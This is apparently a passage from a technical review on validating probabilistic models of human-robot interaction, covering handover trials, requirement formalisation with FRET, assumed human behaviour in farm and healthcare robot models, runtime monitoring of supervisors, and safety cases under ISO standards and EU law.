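| 100 real handovers with ten people | 88% |
| 500 simulated handovers after corrections | 87.8% |
| PRISM model with measured sensor failure rates, applied to every reading | almost 100% |
| The same rates, applied once per handover | 90.0% |
| With dropped objects added | 88.2% |
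| With a software crash added | 88.0% |

The simulated robot sometimes dropped the object, which the PRISM model did not allow for. To find out which was right, the team had the real robot pick up and carry the object 100 times, and it dropped the object three times. The PRISM model was therefore wrong to leave out drops, but the simulation produced far too many. The team corrected the simulation by using more realistic weights, materials and joint limits.

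In the trials with people, 12 handovers failed. The robot dropped the object twice, failed to sense the person's pull seven times and misjudged the position of the hand three times. When the team put these sensor failure rates into the PRISM model, its result hardly changed. They had counted failures per handover, but the model applied the rates to every reading and let the robot keep taking readings until all three sensors agreed or 100 seconds had passed. Allowing only one reading per handover fixed this mismatch.

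The longer simulation also exposed a crash in the motion-planning software that the robot's control code could not handle. The crash happened once in 500 runs. At that rate, 100 real handovers would have had only an 18% chance of revealing it.

The corrected PRISM model matches the observed 88% success rate to within 0.2 percentage points, but this is weak evidence for the model because its failure rates come mostly from the same 100 handovers. Those handovers give a 95% range of about 80% to 94% for the true success rate. Two of the ten people accounted for seven of the failures, and treating people rather than handovers as the sample widens the range to roughly 78% to 98%. The true rate is probably below the factory target of 95%, but ten people are too few to be sure. A stronger test would have been to predict the success rate of ten new people before they tried the task.

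Agreement is also weak evidence when all the methods share an assumption. One requirement was that the robot must not let go if the person is not ready. In the experiments, everyone was always ready, so no trial tested it. The simulation met the requirement in all 53 tests that covered it, but the check counted a person as ready whenever the sensors reported it, so a sensor error could not count as a failure. PRISM gave a probability of 1 that the requirement holds, but in a model where people are always attentive and sensors never report readiness wrongly. These results do not show what happens when a distracted person reaches for the object. Webster and colleagues had deliberately limited the study to practised, cooperative users.

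Other requirements could be checked with only some of the methods. The robot broke its starting speed limit in 20 of 98 real trials and 63 of 500 simulated ones, but the PRISM model did not include speed, so it could not check this limit. The simulation could not test the speed limit for a hand within 10 centimetres of a person, because its robot and person never came that close.

When methods still disagree, Webster and colleagues suggest claiming only the lowest figure. If three methods give reliabilities of 92%, 98% and 93%, the claim would be "at least 92%". This is sensible only after checking for errors the methods share, since these could make all three figures too high.

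Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues extend the approach to swarms in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* and take the numbers in their formal models from simulations. This makes the numbers traceable, but any error in a simulation carries over into the formal model, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement with real robots.

### From hazards to formulas

A hazard analysis, a systematic search for what could go wrong, is a good way to find states missing from the model. It normally produces requirements in ordinary language, and translating them into logic can introduce new faults. In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) started with 146 requirements for a robot that helps people dress. They rewrote them in the structured English of FRET, a NASA tool that translates such sentences into temporal logic. After they split some requirements and removed duplicates,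 117 remained.

To translate the requirements, the team had to replace vague words with numbers. "Timely" corrective action became action within 30 seconds, and detecting possible collisions with "a high level of accuracy" became detection with probability at least 0.9. Both figures came from an expert's experience of laboratory trials. A robot that only just meets the second requirement would miss one possible collision in ten on average, and over ten independent collision risks it would have a 65% chance of missing at least one.

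FRET also found a conflict between the robot's rules. One had the robot immediately confirm an ambiguous or risky command, while others had it use several means of communication before confirming a command that was incomplete or hard to hear over noise. The team proposed a revision but did not report whether it removed the conflict. The conflict check ignores probabilities, so it cannot detect when two probability limits are impossible to meet together.

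Some meaning was also lost. The original list required the robot to listen for the user's speech while talking, and to stop talking when the user spoke. Both requirements became the same formula, under which the robot stops talking once it has detected speech, so a robot that never listens would satisfy it. Chakraborty and colleagues note that a valid formula is not necessarily the right one, and they have not yet checked the formulas against a model of the robot.

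### Results that depend on chosen human numbers

A study can use sound software and a careful hazard analysis without having any data about people. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (Adam, Ye and colleagues, 2025) models a robot that treats strawberry plants with ultraviolet light to control mildew. The light can injure people's eyes, and an earlier analysis found that the risk is highest when a worker approaches from the side while the robot is moving between rows. The model counts anyone within 3 metres at that moment as injured.

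A person approaching the robot decides at three boundaries whether to go on. The team set these probabilities according to how well the person understands the danger:

| Person | Probability of going on at each boundary | All three |
|---|---|---|
| Determined to reach the robot | 1, 1, 1 | 100% |
| Unaware of the risk but cautious | 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 | 24.5% |
| Aware of the risk | 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 | 7.5% |

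According to the study, an ordinary detection system reduces the risk of injury by a factor of 10 compared with no detection, and a very good one by a factor of 100. The comparison is useful for deciding which sensor to buy, but the injury probabilities depend on the numbers in the table, for which Adam and colleagues report no measurements. Even the comparison assumes that the detector's errors are independent. Leaves that hide a worker at 8 metres may still hide them at 5, in which case the robot's second chance to detect them would help less.

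The formula also has a weakness, because it gives only the probability that someone is in the danger zone during a row change when the clock reads exactly t. It leaves out anyone the light injured earlier if that person has since left or the robot has started along the next row. Replacing "exactly t" with "at most t" would give the probability of an injury so far, which can be considerably higher.

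In a healthcare example, Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, studied a robot that leads a patient along a corridor. The patient's fatigue after t seconds of walking from a rested start is

F(t) = 1 − e^(−0.005t)

where 1 means complete exhaustion. Fatigue falls again when the robot stops. The robot in the model starts and stops at random, and the corridor has no end. The probability that the patient collapses while the robot is moving is negligible for five minutes and passes 90% after two hours.

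These figures are a reason to make the robot account for fatigue, but they don't predict how often patients collapse. The rate of 0.005 is a choice, and patients differ greatly. The formula's fatigue value for a patient who starts rested never reaches 1. It reaches 0.95 after ten minutes and 0.99 after about 15, so the result depends on how near to 1 counts as exhaustion. Lestingi and colleagues propose that the robot stop when the patient falls behind or a wearable device detects signs of tiredness.

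The group's later work adds some of the missing checks. In *Specification, stochastic modeling and analysis of interactive service robotic applications*, Lestingi, Zerla and colleagues (2023) compared the computed results with runs of a real mobile robot. The group has also added human errors to the model and introduced an algorithm that learns an updated model of the person from field data.

### Monitoring the assumptions in use

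Testing before deployment cannot show how people will behave a year later. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) point out in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* that assumptions such as a perfect model of the robot and its surroundings do not hold in practice. Runtime monitoring checks such assumptions while the system is working and switches to safer behaviour when they fail.

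*Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for the dressing robot. Its Markov chain has ten stages and covers one hazard, a garment that snags. Before use, software turns requirements such as "the robot abandons the task with probability below 10%" into algebraic formulas. During dressing, the robot only inserts its latest estimates into these formulas, which takes far less time than running a model checker. If a risk passes its threshold, the robot slows down, reduces its force or stops.

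It updates each estimate from sensor readings and the user's responses:

estimate = c₀/(c₀ + k) × prior + k/(c₀ + k) × average of the observations

Here k is the number of observations and c₀ is how many observations the prior is worth. The average gives recent observations more weight.

The same method could monitor the supervisor in the five-task example. Suppose the prior for the catch rate at low trust is 0.9 and counts as 20 observations, and the supervisor then catches only five of ten planted errors. If all 30 observations have equal weight, the estimate falls to 20/30 × 0.9 + 10/30 × 0.5 = 0.77. The formula from the previous section then gives an accident risk of 7.6%, above the 5% limit, so the robot should ask before every task.

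With these settings, three misses in ten are enough to trigger the change. This is how often it would happen:

| True catch rate | Accident risk under the original policy | Monitor reacts after ten planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.9% | 7% |
| 80% | 6.7% | 32% |
| 50% | 15.0% | 95% |

The monitor reliably detects when a supervisor has almost stopped checking, but it will often miss a smaller decline in checking that also breaks the requirement. Planting more errors would help detect these smaller declines, but it would also cause more interruptions.

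Giving recent observations more weight makes a monitor react faster but makes its estimates less steady. If each observation counts for 10% more than the one before it, the average never reflects more than about 21 observations' worth of information, however long the monitor runs. In the formula by Rafiq and colleagues, though, the prior's share keeps shrinking as the number of observations, k, grows. After a thousand observations, an estimate of 90% would still have a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, and the prior would do almost nothing to steady it. Replacing k with the effective number of observations would keep the prior's share from shrinking toward zero.

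A monitor should also react to events that the model rules out, without waiting for an average to change. If a person takes an action to which the model assigns zero probability, the computed risk no longer applies.

The usual response to a failed assumption is to move to a lower level of autonomy, but this can be dangerous when it is the person who has failed. A car that finds its driver asleep must not hand over control. A robot whose supervisor has stopped watching can ask for approval, since it waits for an answer before acting. If the supervisor approves everything without reading it, the robot has to stop or call someone else. The designer should therefore choose a fallback that does not depend on the failed assumption, and include the switch to it in the verified model.

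The system can also show its predictions to the person. In *Successful Swarms*, Gu, Hunt and colleagues added a display to a simulator in which an operator manages delivery drones. The display shows the probability that the drones will complete their current deliveries and the whole mission, and the operator can ask how adding a drone would change it. Calculating the probability exactly took almost three days for four drones and ran out of memory for five. Statistical model checking took at most a second for four drones and was always within 2% of the exact answer.

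The 2% measures only how closely the approximation matches the model. To test how well the model predicts missions, the team could collect missions with a displayed success probability of about 80% and count how many succeeded. Gu and colleagues leave to future work whether operators find the display useful and how they respond to it. The display might change the behaviour that a joint model would have to describe, because an operator who sees 95% may watch the drones less closely.

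### What a safety case may claim

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use under stated conditions. Webster and colleagues cite work that separates the safety argument from the confidence argument, which justifies relying on the evidence. For a joint model, the computed probability belongs in the safety argument and the tests described above in the confidence argument.

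A case for the five-task robot could claim that the accident risk is at most 5% per run when the robot asks for approval at high trust, as long as certain conditions hold. Each condition needs evidence before deployment and a check afterwards:

| Condition | Evidence before deployment | Check in service |
|---|---|---|
| The robot errs in at most 10% of tasks | Trials with independently checked results | Audits of randomly chosen tasks |
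| Supervisors with low trust catch at least 87% of errors | Planted errors, with supervisors not used to build the model | More planted errors |
| Trusting supervisors reject at least 95% of faulty proposals | Planted faulty proposals | More planted proposals |
| The robot recognises when trust is high | Comparison of its estimates with behaviour and questionnaires | Regular repeats of the comparison |

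The claim applies only to the kinds of task, supervisor and shift length in the evidence. It should state the confidence level and whether the 5% applies to each supervisor or to the average. If nobody has measured the human numbers, as in the strawberry study, the case can support the claim that one design is safer than another under the stated assumptions, but not that the risk is below a limit.

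Engineers can already use computed probabilities when applying safety standards. Adam and colleagues refer to ISO 18497, for highly automated farm machines, and IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related control systems. They say such standards define safety as the absence of unacceptable risk and require engineers to identify, measure and monitor risks. Their detectors reduce risk by factors of 10 and 100, which they equate with the first two "safety integrity levels" of IEC 61508. A computed reduction alone does not meet either level, because the standard also sets requirements for the hardware and the development process. Webster and colleagues took requirements such as the speed limit near a person from ISO standards for industrial, personal care and collaborative robots.

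European law is also relevant to the human model. The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 requires manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, so a model in which every supervisor follows the instructions is not enough. The AI Act of 2024 requires designers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to understand a system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and intervene or stop it. The Act sets no minimum catch rate. Unlike a warning in the manual, a catch rate measured with planted errors lets a manufacturer show how well the oversight works.
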